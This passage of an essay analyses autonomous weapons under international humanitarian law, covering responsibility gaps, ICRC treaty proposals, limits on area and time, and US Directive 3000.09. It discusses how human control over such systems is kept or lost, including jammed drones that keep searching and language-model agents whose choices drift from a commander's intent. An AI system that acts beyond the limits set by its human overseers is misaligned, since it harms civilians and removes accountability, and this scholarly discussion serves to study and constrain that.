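*Distinction* requires attackers to direct force only at combatants and military objectives. An object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to the enemy's military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage at that moment. A tank normally qualifies. A civilian bus qualifies while it carries troops to the front, but not when it goes back to carrying civilians. Combatants become protected when they surrender, or when wounds or sickness leave them defenceless.

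*Proportionality* forbids an attack if the attacker should expect the harm to civilians to be excessive compared with the military advantage. The attacker makes this judgment before the attack, so a bad result does not by itself prove a breach.

The principle of *precautions* requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify the target, choose weapons and methods that reduce harm to civilians, and call off the attack if it turns out to be unlawful. They must also warn civilians when circumstances permit.

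Autonomous weapons make this harder because the person who activates one doesn't know exactly what it will hit or when. *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), a position paper from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), concludes that commanders must judge every strike the weapon could make while it is active, allowing for changes they could reasonably foresee.

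A weapon might be able to find either of two identical radars, one in an empty field and the other against the wall of a crowded block of flats. A commander might lawfully attack the first but not the second. On the ICRC's reading of the law, the commander may not launch the weapon without some way to keep it from attacking the second. A better sensor wouldn't solve this, because the weapon would identify both radars correctly. It would also have to detect the flats and weigh the lives in them against the value of the radar, and the ICRC holds that people cannot delegate that legal judgment to a machine. The ICRC acknowledges that governments disagree about how many such limits follow from existing law.

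### Whether machines could obey the law better

The American roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued since the late 2000s that robots could eventually follow these rules better than soldiers do. A robot feels no fear, anger or desire for revenge. It doesn't have to protect itself, so it can hold fire until it is sure, and if it waits too long the army loses only a machine. Arkin also expected robots to avoid the "scenario fulfillment" that may have misled the crew of the Vincennes. He proposed an "ethical governor", software between the targeting system and the weapon that blocks any attack that would break a coded rule.

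The most persuasive part of this argument is that a machine can hold fire. Even one with poor sensors can wait, provided that its army is willing to lose it. The ethical governor is less convincing because it can apply its rules only to the sensor data. If the detector has labelled a farmer as a rifleman, the governor may approve the attack. A commander can also still give an order out of revenge. Some soldiers would refuse it, but a machine will carry it out unless it has a rule against such orders.

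Kevin Jon Heller (2023), a professor of international law, thinks critics compare machines with an ideal human, when real soldiers are often tired, frightened and biased. In *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons*, he argues that a state may use an autonomous weapon in a particular kind of combat only if it shows that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as human soldiers. He thinks machines may meet this standard in the air and at sea in the near future, but perhaps never in close fighting in dense cities.

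People make terrible mistakes. In *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, Crootof (2026) lists two American strikes in Afghanistan. One killed at least 42 people at a medical facility in 2015, and the other killed ten civilians, seven of them children, in 2021. In the 2021 strike, the Americans had misidentified the people they attacked. A machine given the same target by the same planners would have killed them too, so whether a machine could prevent such a mistake depends on which human task it takes over.

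Two replies to Heller appeared in 2025. Bo (2025), in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*, points out that there are no clear benchmarks for how often people choose the wrong target. Heller answers that psychologists have studied how people decide under stress, and that there are extensive statistics on how accurately soldiers shoot. But shooting accurately is a different skill from choosing the right target, and laboratory tasks are only a rough guide to combat. Heller puts the burden of proof on the state that wants to use the weapon, so the lack of figures for humans counts against that state. Bo's objection therefore makes Heller's test harder to pass but doesn't refute it.

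Schwarz and Renic (2025), in *On the Pitfalls of Technophilic Reason*, question Heller's evidence for autonomous weapons. He had cited two companies' claims of about 95% accuracy. One was for general object recognition, and the other came from a promotional video for a product that looks for concealed weapons in places like shopping malls. Neither figure is much evidence of accuracy on a battlefield. Schwarz and Renic call the belief that machines will morally outperform soldiers "an article of faith". Heller replies that it is a prediction that evidence could disprove, and asks whether his critics would still object if machines killed fewer civilians. Schwarz and Renic probably would, since they also hold that a machine cannot understand what killing means.

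Heller and his critics also disagree about what kind of judgment the law requires. Heller argues that most legal categories depend on things a camera can see, such as a uniform, a tank or raised hands. He concedes that some cases need human judgment, such as two boys playing with toy guns. The ICRC gives harder examples. A civilian who steals weapons from a base to sell them remains protected, but one who steals them to help the enemy may lose that protection. Belgium and France treat a white flag as surrender, while Canada and the United States treat it as a request to talk. Heller's argument is persuasive for warships but much less so for people on foot. It also offers little support on proportionality, because a camera can't see whether a number of deaths is excessive.

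Comparing soldiers with machines also leaves out combinations of the two. Suppose that in 1,000 attacks soldiers would hit the wrong target 30 times, an autonomous weapon 20 times, and the same weapon with a person approving each target 12 times. The autonomous weapon passes Heller's test. But the duty to take precautions covers the choice of weapon and method, so an army should probably have a person approve each target if that is feasible. In other cases, the person might only add mistakes by overruling correct identifications. Heller accepts this reasoning, and wants people in the loop when the machine is untrustworthy but not when it is reliable.

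### Sparrow's responsibility gap

Robert Sparrow, who later co-wrote the minotaur argument, published the best-known argument about responsibility in 2007, in an article called "Killer Robots". It goes roughly as follows:

1. To fight a war justly, there must be someone who can fairly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. A sufficiently autonomous weapon makes choices that its makers and users do not control and cannot fully predict.
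3. The programmers cannot fairly answer for those choices, especially if they warned the army that the weapon might attack the wrong targets.
4. The commander cannot fairly answer for them either, because the commander's orders did not determine them.
5. The machine cannot answer for them, because nobody can meaningfully punish it.
6. So nobody can answer for the deaths, and using the weapon is wrong.

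The usual reply is to reject step 4. If a commander launches a weapon knowing that nobody can predict what it will attack, the launch is reckless and the commander can answer for that. If the weapon is predictable, the commander answers for its results much as an artillery officer answers for a barrage. Sparrow considered this reply and thought it unfair to blame officers for choices they did not control. That worry is reasonable for a junior officer who was ordered to use the weapon, but then the superiors who approved its use can answer for it.

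The reply doesn't cover a freak error by a well-tested weapon under a careful commander. Heller argues that war already has such cases. A soldier who honestly mistakes a civilian vehicle for a tank commits no crime, and neither does someone who fires a normally reliable missile that malfunctions. He thinks the responsibility gap matters only if autonomous weapons make it larger.

Whether autonomous weapons widen the responsibility gap depends on whether one measures the share or the number of wrongful deaths for which nobody can be held responsible. Suppose soldiers wrongly kill 30 people and courts can hold someone responsible for ten of those deaths, while machines wrongly kill 12 people and courts can hold nobody responsible. Using machines raises the share from two thirds to all of the deaths, but lowers the number from 20 to 12. Sparrow's first premise makes the share important, though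 the victims would presumably care more about the number.

Bo rejects the assumption that the existing gap is inevitable. In a long targeting process, everyone can blame someone else's estimate, and calling the result a "mistake" can hide faults that the organisation could have fixed. Courts may also blame the wrong person. Bo cites aviation research which found that pilots continued to be blamed even as automated systems took over more of the flying. Bo expects the law to adapt to human-machine systems by paying more attention to whether people knew of a risk or failed to supervise, and less to whether they directly intended the harm.

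Sparrow's argument is much weaker if the weapon is perfectly accurate. A weapon that attacked only lawful targets of the class its commander had chosen would be doing what the commander wanted, so it would be natural to hold the commander responsible. Someone could still object that a person should have decided on each death, but that objection is more about what the attacker owes the victim than about finding someone to blame.

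### Dignity and mercy

Christof Heyns, a South African jurist and former United Nations investigator of unlawful killings, argued that the rights to life and dignity rule out fully autonomous weapons, even if they might sometimes protect people better (Heyns, 2017). The philosopher Peter Asaro wants to prohibit autonomous weapons to preserve "human morality, dignity, justice, and law" (quoted in *Autonomous weapon systems*, ICRC Humanitarian Law & Policy Blog, 2018). On this view, anyone who kills a person should at least recognise that person as a human being, and software that matches a shape or a patch of heat to a stored profile cannot do so.

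Heller objects that killing with artillery and bombs involves no more regard for the victims than killing with autonomous weapons. Gun crews fire at coordinates, and soldiers sometimes shoot into places where an enemy might be hiding, without knowing who is there. *In defense of virtuous autonomous systems* adds that drone operators often watch a target for hours and get to know the target's family far better than an artillery officer would. The Atlantic Council's *Autonomous weapons are the moral choice* points out that landmines, in use for more than a century, kill without anyone choosing the victim. That example can also support Heyns, since most countries have banned anti-personnel mines, although mainly because of the harm they do to civilians.

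Schwarz and Renic reply that a soldier who cannot see the victims still understands what it means to kill. But so does the commander who launches an autonomous weapon. The remaining difference is that the soldier decides to fire at a particular trench now, while the commander decides that a weapon may later fire at whoever fits a description. That difference is small if the weapon strikes within a minute and much larger if it searches for hours.

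*Lethal autonomous weapon systems and respect for human dignity* proposes that a weapon meets a basic standard of respect if it acts as a responsible combatant would. A good enough machine could meet that standard, so dignity would become another question about performance. Heyns takes a stricter position and would reject full autonomy even if machines would kill only five civilians in an operation where soldiers would kill ten. Five more people would then die, which Heller finds ethically problematic.

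Heyns's defenders can answer that the law already forbids some ways of fighting without counting lives. States have banned lasers designed to blind soldiers permanently, though they allow many weapons that kill them. This shows that a dignity rule is possible, but unlike a blinded soldier, the five extra civilians would be dead. In *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity* (2018), even Sharkey, who supports a ban, does not consider dignity the most compelling reason for it.

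The argument from mercy is that a machine that obeyed the law perfectly might have shot the girl whom Scharre's team spared. Shereshevsky and Shany (2025), in *Programmed to Obey*, also stress the limits of law. They seek a basis in human rights law for a duty to keep meaningful human control, though that standard has no agreed definition. Heller doubts that sparing lawful targets makes war more humane overall, because a spared scout may get other people killed and soldiers may feel compassion mainly for people who resemble them.

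### When the commander has approved only a class of target

Suppose a commander sends a drone to attack military lorries on a supply road. The commander approves that class of target and expects to use video to choose which lorries to hit, but has set the drone to continue by itself if it loses its link. Jamming cuts the link, and ten minutes later the drone destroys a similar lorry that is carrying civilians away from the fighting.

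The commander could probably have foreseen this. Jamming is common, as Jajcay's record of failed sorties shows, and civilians often flee by road in whatever vehicles they can find. The commander should therefore have decided whether to launch on the assumption that the link would fail. If the army had closed the road to civilians and watched it all morning, the commander might have had no reason to expect the same deaths.

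Scouts could have watched the road before launch, and the operator could have looked at the video until the link failed. After that, nobody could verify anything, and the law requires only feasible precautions. That does not excuse the commander, who decided beforehand that the drone would keep searching if it lost the link, rather than crash or turn back. The ICRC argues that using an autonomous weapon cannot justify skipping a precaution that another available weapon would have allowed. If the army had a suitable drone with a fibre-optic cable, the commander may have had a duty to use it.

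Criminal intent is harder to show. Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026) that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. A commander whose weapon kills unforeseeably while out of contact is therefore unlikely to face prosecution. Even a foreseeable death may not establish that intent. Suppose the commander knows that 5% of the lorries the drones attack will be civilian. The commander can truthfully expect any one drone to make a lawful strike. But if 100 drones each attack one lorry and their errors are independent, the chance that at least one lorry is civilian is 1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 99%. The commander is then almost certain that civilians will die, but cannot say in which attack.

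The ICRC treats each target that a weapon selects and engages as a separate attack, so a prosecutor would have only the 5% figure for each attack. Bo expects that a law based on knowledge of risk would handle such a case better. Prosecutors might also argue that the whole operation was indiscriminate, without claiming that the commander wanted any civilian to die.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz asks who intended the three deaths at the petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, since the operators "selected a target category, not a victim". The question is fair, but it is easier to answer here than in the lorry case. According to Ukrainian investigators, people had chosen that particular petrol station, and anyone could have foreseen that customers would be there. A prosecutor would still have to identify the planners and prove what they knew.

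Even if no prosecution succeeds, the state is still responsible for what its armed forces do and may owe compensation. Castellanos-Jankiewicz also wants enforceable duties for states that field unpredictable weapons and liability for the companies that build them. Neither would require proof of what a commander intended, though making a state pay during a war is difficult.

Better software could have saved the people in the lorry by recognising them as civilians. Heyns's objection would still apply if the weapon had found and killed a soldier driving a military lorry, even though that attack might have been lawful.

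### Banning weapons aimed at people

The ICRC would allow some autonomous weapons, but it has called for limits on them since 2015. Its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposes treaty language for two of these limits. One clause would prohibit autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", and any whose target profile represents people. Another would allow the rest to target only military objectives *by nature*, such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. The ICRC would also limit where and for how long armies may use them.

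Landmine treaties set the precedent for treating people and vehicles differently as targets. In 1997 many states agreed to ban mines that a person sets off, but not mines that a vehicle sets off. The ICRC supports a similar split for autonomous weapons, mainly because a person's legal status can change within seconds, while a tank usually remains a military objective. It also worries that police forces and armed groups would acquire weapons that target people.

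Here is how the two clauses would apply to some targets:

| Target of the autonomous weapon | Does the ban on targeting people cover it? | Does the limit to objects military by nature exclude it? |
|---|---|---|
| Incoming rocket | No | No |
| Tank with its crew inside | No | No |
| Soldier on foot | Yes | Yes |
| Civilian bus carrying troops | No | Yes |
| Propane tanks at a petrol station | No | Yes |

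The last row describes the Zaporizhzhia drone, if the investigators read its code correctly. A ban on targeting people would not have covered it, because its software searched for tanks of gas. The second clause therefore matters just as much for civilians. The draft that government experts prepared for the 2026 treaty conference contained neither clause, although earlier versions had included the second.

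The crewed tank is the hardest case for the proposal, under which an autonomous weapon could lawfully kill all four people inside a tank, or ten in an armoured personnel carrier, but not one rifleman walking beside the vehicle. If the objection is that no machine should choose to kill a person, this distinction makes little sense, because the weapon still kills the crew, and does so without its software detecting them.

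The distinction is much easier to defend as a way of preventing mistakes. Few civilians drive tanks, and a tank's shape is easier to recognise than a person's intentions. But a weapon that recognises only tanks may still fire at one whose crew have climbed out to surrender, and kill them. So the proposal follows mainly from the arguments about accuracy, and people who support it for the sake of dignity have accepted a compromise.

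Some vehicles are hard to classify. A soldier on a motorcycle is almost as exposed as one on foot, and a sensor might respond to the engine, the rider or both. One test would be whether the weapon would still attack if the vehicle were empty. A weapon that attacks a motorcycle only when somebody is sitting on it would fail. The test would not help with a civilian motorcycle that an army has borrowed, but the second clause would exclude that anyway.

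In August 2026 the UN secretary-general and the ICRC's president warned that the world was "dangerously close to crossing a moral red line", meaning the targeting of humans by machines, according to ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules*. If Kokhanovskyy's account of the drones near Bakhmut is true, machines had already targeted humans there. *Machines should not make life and death decisions*, published on the ICRC's blog on 3 December 2026, calls for a specific ban on weapons aimed at people.

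Such a ban would make defence harder for an army short of soldiers, which could not leave a gun to stop infantry by itself, even if tests showed that the gun made fewer mistakes than frightened sentries. The army could still use autonomous weapons against the armoured vehicles that carry the infantry, and have a person approve each shot at the soldiers who get out. Jamming need not prevent this, because a stationary gun can be connected to its operator by cable.

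## Human control set before launch

An army can connect a stationary gun to its operator by cable, but not a missile that searches for ships far out at sea. The people who launch such a missile can still decide what it may attack, where, for how long and how many times. These limits still apply when jamming cuts off communication with the missile. How much control they give depends on how well people can predict, at launch, what the weapon will encounter.

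### Five limits and the errors they reduce

The ICRC has recommended limits of this kind since 2021. In *Autonomous weapons*, it says one purpose of limiting area, duration and scale is to allow human judgment "in relation to a specific attack". The ICRC wants a treaty to require the limits, each of which reduces a different error, but an army could adopt all of them by itself.

| Limit | Error it reduces | What can still go wrong |
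|---|---|---|
| Type of target, such as only tanks or warships | Attacking civilian objects that resemble the target, or that no longer serve the enemy | The weapon may attack a friendly tank, or one whose crew is surrendering |
| Area | Coming across civilian objects that nobody checked for | The weapon may misjudge its own position and leave the area |
| Duration | Acting on information that is out of date | Traffic can change within minutes |
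| Number of attacks | Repeating the same mistake | The first attack may be the wrong one |
| Situation of use, such as only where there are no civilians | Harming civilians near a lawful target, as well as mistaking them for one | Somebody has to keep civilians out |

If nobody can supervise the weapon and switch it off, the ICRC would also require a mechanism that makes it destroy or disable itself.

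Treaties have used similar limits. A 1907 convention required naval mines to become harmless when the navy that laid them lost control of them. The Convention on Cluster Munitions permits a weapon with fewer than ten explosive submunitions if each one engages a single object and can destroy and deactivate itself. The CBU-105 has 40 warheads, which exceeds that limit.

The ICRC argues that its limits match what most armed forces already do. It says they generally use autonomous weapons against missiles, radars and warships, mostly where there are no civilians, and almost always with a supervisor who can intervene. But the practice is already changing, because the drones reported near Bakhmut and in Zaporizhzhia had no supervisor and flew at soldiers and a petrol station. Defense One (2021) reported that Peter Maurer, then the ICRC's president, had warned of growing interest in weapons that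 attack more kinds of target "over greater areas and longer durations".

### How the size of the search changes the risk

The effect of limiting the area is the easiest to calculate. For a weapon that searches an area once:

expected wrong attacks = similar-looking civilian objects per square kilometre × area searched × chance of a false match

Suppose there are two civilian vehicles per square kilometre, and the software has a 1% chance of mistaking each one for a military lorry. A search of 4 square kilometres covers eight civilian vehicles and leads to an average of 0.08 wrong attacks per mission, or about one every 12 missions. With the same software, a search of 100 square kilometres covers 200 civilian vehicles and leads to an average of 2 wrong attacks per mission.

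Limiting the weapon to one attack would cap the harm, but in the larger area that attack would probably hit the wrong vehicle. Suppose each area also contains one military lorry, which the software recognises 90% of the time, and the weapon attacks the first match it finds. If it comes across the vehicles in random order, it will attack a civilian vehicle on about 4% of flights over the small area and 60% of flights over the large one.

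The formula applies to a fixed set of vehicles, but on a busy road new ones keep arriving. If the weapon circles over the 4-square-kilometre area for an hour and each vehicle spends five minutes there, another 96 will enter, and the expected number of wrong attacks rises from 0.08 to 1.04. That is about half the number expected from searching 100 square kilometres once.

A longer flight also gives the software more chances to misidentify the same vehicle. If each check of a parked car had a 1% chance of a false match and the mistakes were independent, the chance of at least one false match in ten checks would be almost 10%. The real figure is probably lower because the car looks much the same each time, but a new angle or shadow could still cause a mistake.

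The commander sets the area but can only estimate the density of vehicles and the chance of a false match. Families fleeing an attack could raise the density tenfold, and unfamiliar conditions could raise the chance of a false match to 5%. Together, these changes would raise the expected number of wrong attacks in the small area from 0.08 to 4. Even the area is uncertain if the enemy jams satellite navigation. If the weapon may be a kilometre off in any direction, a commander who sets a box of 2 by 2 kilometres has to know what is in a box of 4 by 4 kilometres, which is four times the area.

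The ICRC's limit on situations of use would rule out both searches, because both areas contain civilians. Many armies would probably reject such a strict rule for fighting on land. They would then have to decide how many expected wrong attacks they would accept, and check their traffic estimates before each launch.

### What CODE's operators still decided

DARPA's Collaborative Operations in Denied Environment (CODE) programme built software for groups of uncrewed aircraft that have to work with little communication. The programme was due to end in 2019, when the Navy would take over the software. According to DARPA's *CODE*, most uncrewed aircraft needed a dedicated pilot and a sensor operator, supported by many analysts. CODE was meant to let one person command a whole group by approving or rejecting joint actions that the aircraft recommended.

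Davidovic, drawing on Scharre's book *Army of None*, lists three decisions an operator makes in a search-and-destroy mission. The operator draws a box around the area to search, confirms the targets the aircraft find, and accepts the plan of attack. With a working link, these decisions keep a human in the loop. The operator can draw the box before the link fails, but can't confirm a target or accept a plan afterward.

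In Arizona tests of DARPA's CODE program, a human commander gave objectives to up to six real and 24 simulated aircraft. With communications and satellite navigation blocked, the aircraft then searched for targets and carried out mock attacks "without live human direction", according to DARPA's *CODE Demonstrates Autonomy and Collaboration with Minimal Human Commands* (2018). Some were "pop-up" targets that were not in the plan. Before CODE, an aircraft that lost its link would revert to its last programmed mission, according to DARPA (2019). With CODE, the group could adapt to new targets and threats.

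This is good evidence that aircraft can cooperate without an operator. It is weaker evidence that a commander's orders can control what the aircraft attack, because DARPA's announcements report completed missions but give no rate of wrong attacks. The commander could not have approved a particular pop-up target in advance, only a description that it later matched.

The test aircraft also flew at about a tenth of the speed of the aircraft due to receive the software. With the same sensors, the faster aircraft would search about ten times the area in the same time, so a time limit that looked safe in Arizona could allow ten times as many false matches in service.

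### The weapon as a subordinate

In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that constant supervision loses much of the benefit of autonomy and gives the enemy a radio link to attack. They propose treating the machine like a subordinate under *mission command*, a practice in many Western armies. The commander sets the purpose, limits and acceptable risk, and subordinates work out how to carry out the mission. This has some intuitive appeal, since officers often lose contact with their units but still command them.

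The term "meaningful human command" comes from Devitt's *Meaningful human command* (2023), which borrows a model from medicine. Patients can write an advance care directive that states which treatments they would refuse if they could no longer decide. Devitt proposes a similar "advance control directive" for a weapon. Commanders would first rehearse with the weapon in simulations, slowing down fast engagements and speeding up slow ones so that they could follow each decision.

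Rehearsal is a sensible answer to the shortage of time, because a commander can think more carefully before launch than an operator can in ten seconds. But Devitt concedes that medical directives have often had little effect on the outcomes that matter, partly because a patient's condition can change quickly. War is at least as unpredictable as illness, and an enemy will try to make the plan fail. Devitt suggests that directives may work for a limited set of functions, and notes that the machine can't revise what the commander authorised.

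Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with an imaginary robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander tells it to report back with a recommendation if a detour would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7%. The vehicle's message doesn't get through, so it takes the detour anyway, and the commander approves the detour partway through.

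That is reasonable for an ambulance, since waiting could kill the patient, but it would be alarming in a weapon. A drone that enlarged its search area because nobody answered would be breaking the only limit left to control it, and the commander's approval afterwards could not undo an attack.

A human subordinate differs from a weapon in other ways too. A lieutenant ordered to attack a convoy can refuse on seeing that it carries refugees. A weapon can break off the attack only if its designers have prepared it to recognise such a case, whereas Scharre's team needed no special rule to spare the girl with the goats. Even after hours without a radio, the lieutenant can explain what happened and why. A reusable drone may bring back a recording, but a drone that explodes on its target usually destroys whatever it recorded. The threat of a court martial also gives the lieutenant a reason to respect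 the limits of an order, but it cannot deter a machine.

Hepworth and colleagues accept part of this. They say a commander can have confidence in a machine, but the two cannot have the mutual trust that mission command relies on. They would place accountability with the military unit as a whole, through its training, rules and testing. That could deal with faults that no single officer could have prevented, but it could also make it easier for everyone involved to blame somebody else, a problem Bo identifies in long targeting processes.

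Hepworth and colleagues also disagree with the ICRC about prediction. They would shape the machine's choices with constraints and preferences, because they think it may be impossible to predict its actions in every circumstance. The ICRC (2026) would prohibit weapons whose functioning and effects people cannot sufficiently understand, predict or explain. In its earlier position paper, the ICRC said that weapons using machine learning are likely to fall into that category.

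For lethal weapons, the ICRC has the stronger argument. An attack can be judged in advance only because the weapon has few possible actions in very constrained settings, though Hepworth and colleagues say such a robot would be of little use to a commander. A weapon that reliably keeps to a small area and one class of target is more like a guided shell than a lieutenant. The comparison with a subordinate fits best when the machine has more freedom, but its behavior is then harder to predict from limits set in advance.

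### The objection that early judgment comes too early

The ICRC concludes that instructions issued before launch are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to take precautions continues after launch.

Elke Schwarz makes a moral version of this objection in *Autonomous weapons systems, Artificial Intelligence and the problem of meaningful human control*. On her account, people act as moral agents only if they know enough about the situation, can reasonably foresee the outcome, and make the decision their own. "Simply knowing what outcome has been specified for the system is not enough", she writes. She also says that people can show mercy when nothing in their orders calls for it.

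Schwarz is mainly concerned with people who work alongside AI during an attack, but her argument also applies to limits set before launch. A commander who authorises attacks on military lorries in a certain area has judged only a description, not the particular lorry that the weapon destroys, and may never learn that its driver was trying to surrender.

She also argues that fast machines push people into quick, automatic thinking, which worsens automation bias. This favours deciding early, because a commander who sets limits the day before is under less pressure. But that commander also knows less about the situation the weapon will meet, so deciding early makes sense only if that situation is unlikely to change much before the attack.

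In her 2022 article, Davidovic sees no significant moral difference between choosing one target and describing a class of targets within a box, as long as the information is equally good. She imagines a person in enemy uniform approaching a base with a rocket launcher. A guard could shoot that person, or the base's defences could fire automatically at anyone who met the same conditions.

She is right that the distance between the person and the attack doesn't matter in itself, but the information is rarely equally good. The automatic defence may have an excellent view and still check only the conditions in its target description, while the guard might notice a white cloth tied to the launcher. The difference is much smaller if the target is a warship, because the description leaves out less that matters.

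In *The End of Human Judgment in the Kill Chain?*, Davidovic (2026) is much more sceptical about AI agents built on language models. Her minimum standard is that human judgment must help explain why a particular outcome occurred. Her example is an order to "maintain air superiority over sector 7". An agent would break this into smaller goals, reorder them when a new radar track appeared, and interpret the order using what it remembered from earlier engagements. By the time it recommended a target, the commander's intention might explain very little about the choice.

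She also does not think that a final human approval would solve this. She compares the person approving to a prosecutor who charges an innocent person after a police officer leaves out evidence of an alibi. The prosecutor signed the papers, but the officer's choice of what to pass on explains the mistake.

Davidovic's standard is useful because it distinguishes between weapons. If a Harpy destroys a radar, the explanation is that somebody sent it to attack radars of that type in that area, and this one was transmitting. The commander's judgment explains most of the outcome, even if it was made two hours earlier. By contrast, an agent with orders to stop a tank attack might infer that the tanks are refuelling nearby and go looking for fuel lorries. The commander may never have considered whether to attack fuel lorries, or how to tell military ones from civilian ones.

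Davidovic limits her conclusion to agents that combine intelligence or manage a battle. She accepts that human judgment can reduce the risks of simpler software that recognises targets for one-way weapons. Her argument is therefore a reason to keep the software simple if people have to set its limits in advance. It doesn't rule out all such limits.

She also recommends building parts of an agent's control software so that no language model interprets them. In a weapon, ordinary code could enforce a boundary, a time limit and a maximum number of attacks that the agent could not change. This would limit how far the damage could spread, though the choices within those limits would still be the agent's rather than the commander's.

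In January 2026 the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a $100 million prize for software that lets people direct uncrewed vehicles in plain language, including constraints and timing. This would be convenient, but the limit set by an instruction to "stay near the road" would depend on how the software interprets "near", so a lethal weapon's boundary should be set in coordinates.

### A radar at sea, a tank column and a person in a town

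Suppose a navy sends a weapon to find a type of targeting radar that only warships carry. If there is one merchant ship per 100 square kilometres, and each has a 0.1% chance of causing a false match, searching 1,000 square kilometres would result in an average of 0.01 wrong attacks. That is an eighth of the figure for the 4 square kilometres of land, even though the area is 250 times as large.

A warship is still a military objective an hour after launch, and at sea there are no civilian buildings near it. Limits set before launch are probably enough for attacks on warships, even with a long search, if the navy excludes ports and knows where its own and neutral warships are. They would not be enough if the weapon searched for ordinary navigation radars, which merchant ships also carry.

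The main problem with a column of tanks is the time since somebody last saw it. If the tanks can move at speed *v*, then after time *t* they could be anywhere in a circle with an area of π(*vt*)². At 20 kilometres an hour across open country, that is about 9 square kilometres after five minutes and 140 after 20 minutes. The drone swarm in Just Security's example, with its 20-minute delay, would have a large area to search.

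The commander can reduce this area by keeping a scout drone over the column until launch, or by using a faster weapon. It also makes sense to cap attacks at the number of tanks the scouts counted. Tanks are easier than lorries to tell from civilian vehicles, so if the commander takes these precautions and no friendly tanks are nearby, limits set in advance are probably enough for a few minutes. After that, the weapon should break off unless somebody has looked again.

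In a town, limiting the search area is not a practical way to make it safe for a weapon to search for people. Suppose 5,000 people live in each square kilometre and the software mistakes 1% of civilians for soldiers. To keep the expected number of wrong attacks at 0.08, the search area would have to be 1,600 square metres, or a square 40 metres on each side. An army that can watch such a small area closely enough to set up the attack can usually have a person approve the shot.

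Limits on area or time also do not help the weapon recognise soldiers who are wounded or surrendering. Before the 1997 ban on anti-personnel mines, states tried similar precautions, with rules on fencing, monitoring and how long mines could stay active. Most states decided that these were not enough.

Limits set before launch work better in a fenced strip along a border, because an army may be able to keep civilians out. But an enemy soldier who crossed the strip to surrender would still be in danger. Against people on foot, such limits can reduce wrongful deaths, but they can't replace a person who looks at the target. A weapon that hunts people in a town should therefore stop attacking when it loses contact with its operator.

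## What present rules allow when time or the link runs out

US policy once contained a similar rule. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), the first version of Directive 3000.09, required designers to ensure that if a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed vehicle lost communications, it could attack only targets that an authorised person had already selected.

The same directive was much less strict about speed. People did not have to ask senior officials before using supervised weapons that fire by themselves to defend a base or a ship against very fast or very numerous attacks. Scharre's slide lists the two reasons side by side, but the directive his working group drafted accepted speed in advance and required a special review before accepting lost communications.

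### Human judgment without human approval

Both versions of the directive require weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Even officers have read this as requiring a human in the loop. In February 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against small drones, said that Pentagon policy required a person to authorise an engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* calls him "simply wrong".

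A 2018 US government paper said that the appropriate level of human judgment can differ between weapons, types of warfare and functions of the same weapon. It said that people exercise judgment when they decide how, when, where and why to use a weapon, and that they need not control it by hand. On this reading, a commander who picks the search area for a Harpy has exercised judgment, even if nobody sees the radar it destroys.

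This flexibility lets one rule cover both a grenade that arrives in half a second and a drone that flies for 20 minutes. It also makes the rule hard to break, because the directive does not define a minimum level of judgment. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive's second version "an inadequate response" to the ethical, legal and security risks.

### What changed in 2023

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the first version in January of that year. These are the clauses that matter most for speed and lost communications:

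| Subject | 2012 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgment | "Appropriate levels" | The same words |
| Limits on an engagement | The weapon must finish within the time its commander intends, or else stop or ask an operator | Adds area and other conditions |
| Supervised defence | No senior review for weapons at a crewed base or aboard a crewed vehicle, if they do not target people | Extends this to weapons elsewhere on a network and to the defence of uncrewed vehicles |
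| Lost communications | Semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles must not choose new targets | No such clause |
| Waiver of the review | Cannot cover the legal review | Doesn't mention this exception |

The 2023 text drops the lost-communications clause but keeps part of its effect. A semi-autonomous weapon avoids the senior review only if it has no mode in which its makers intend it to work autonomously. A drone designed to fly to an operator's target but search for its own when jammed has such a mode, so senior officials must approve it. The 2012 text also allowed designers to seek approval for such a weapon, so the two versions lead to much the same result when the change of behaviour is deliberate.

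The difference is larger when a jammed drone switches targets by accident, as when its software loses a truck in smoke and locks onto a bus. The old clause required designers to prevent this. The new exemption depends on what designers intended, and they never intended the drone to attack a bus. They still have a general duty to reduce failures, including those that jamming causes, but the 2023 text adds that this means reducing wrong attacks to "acceptable levels", not minimizing risk by never attacking.

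For a jammed weapon, the limit on time and area may matter more. A weapon that can't complete an engagement within its commander's intentions has to stop or get further instructions, and a jammed weapon can't get them, so it has to stop. But if the commander intended it to keep searching a certain area for ten minutes after losing its link, it can do so.

Scharre (2023), in *NOTEWORTHY*, concludes that the Pentagon cannot field autonomous weapons that are "unbounded in time and geography". The current directive improves on the 2012 text, which limited only time, but it sets no maximum, so even a search of 100 square kilometres would count as bounded.

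The directive does not apply to mines or to munitions that an operator guides by hand through a wire. The second exemption probably covers a drone that a pilot controls through a fibre-optic cable, which makes sense because the pilot keeps control until impact.

### Defence against sudden and mass attacks

A defensive weapon is exempt from the senior review only if it attacks nothing but equipment and a supervisor can stop it "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". If it protects a crewed base or vehicle, the attack it intercepts must also be time-critical or large enough to overwhelm the defences. The supervisor doesn't have to be able to prevent the first shot, so the exemption can cover weapons that respond in a second or two.

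To be exempt from review under the directive's 2012 text, a weapon had to be in the same place as the people it protected. As Scharre explains, they could then shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned. The 2023 text also exempts a distant launcher connected by a network. An enemy may be able to jam that connection, so a weapon exempted because it had a supervisor could lose that supervisor during an attack. The directive has no specific rule for this. One sensible rule would let the launcher keep firing at incoming missiles but not at aircraft.

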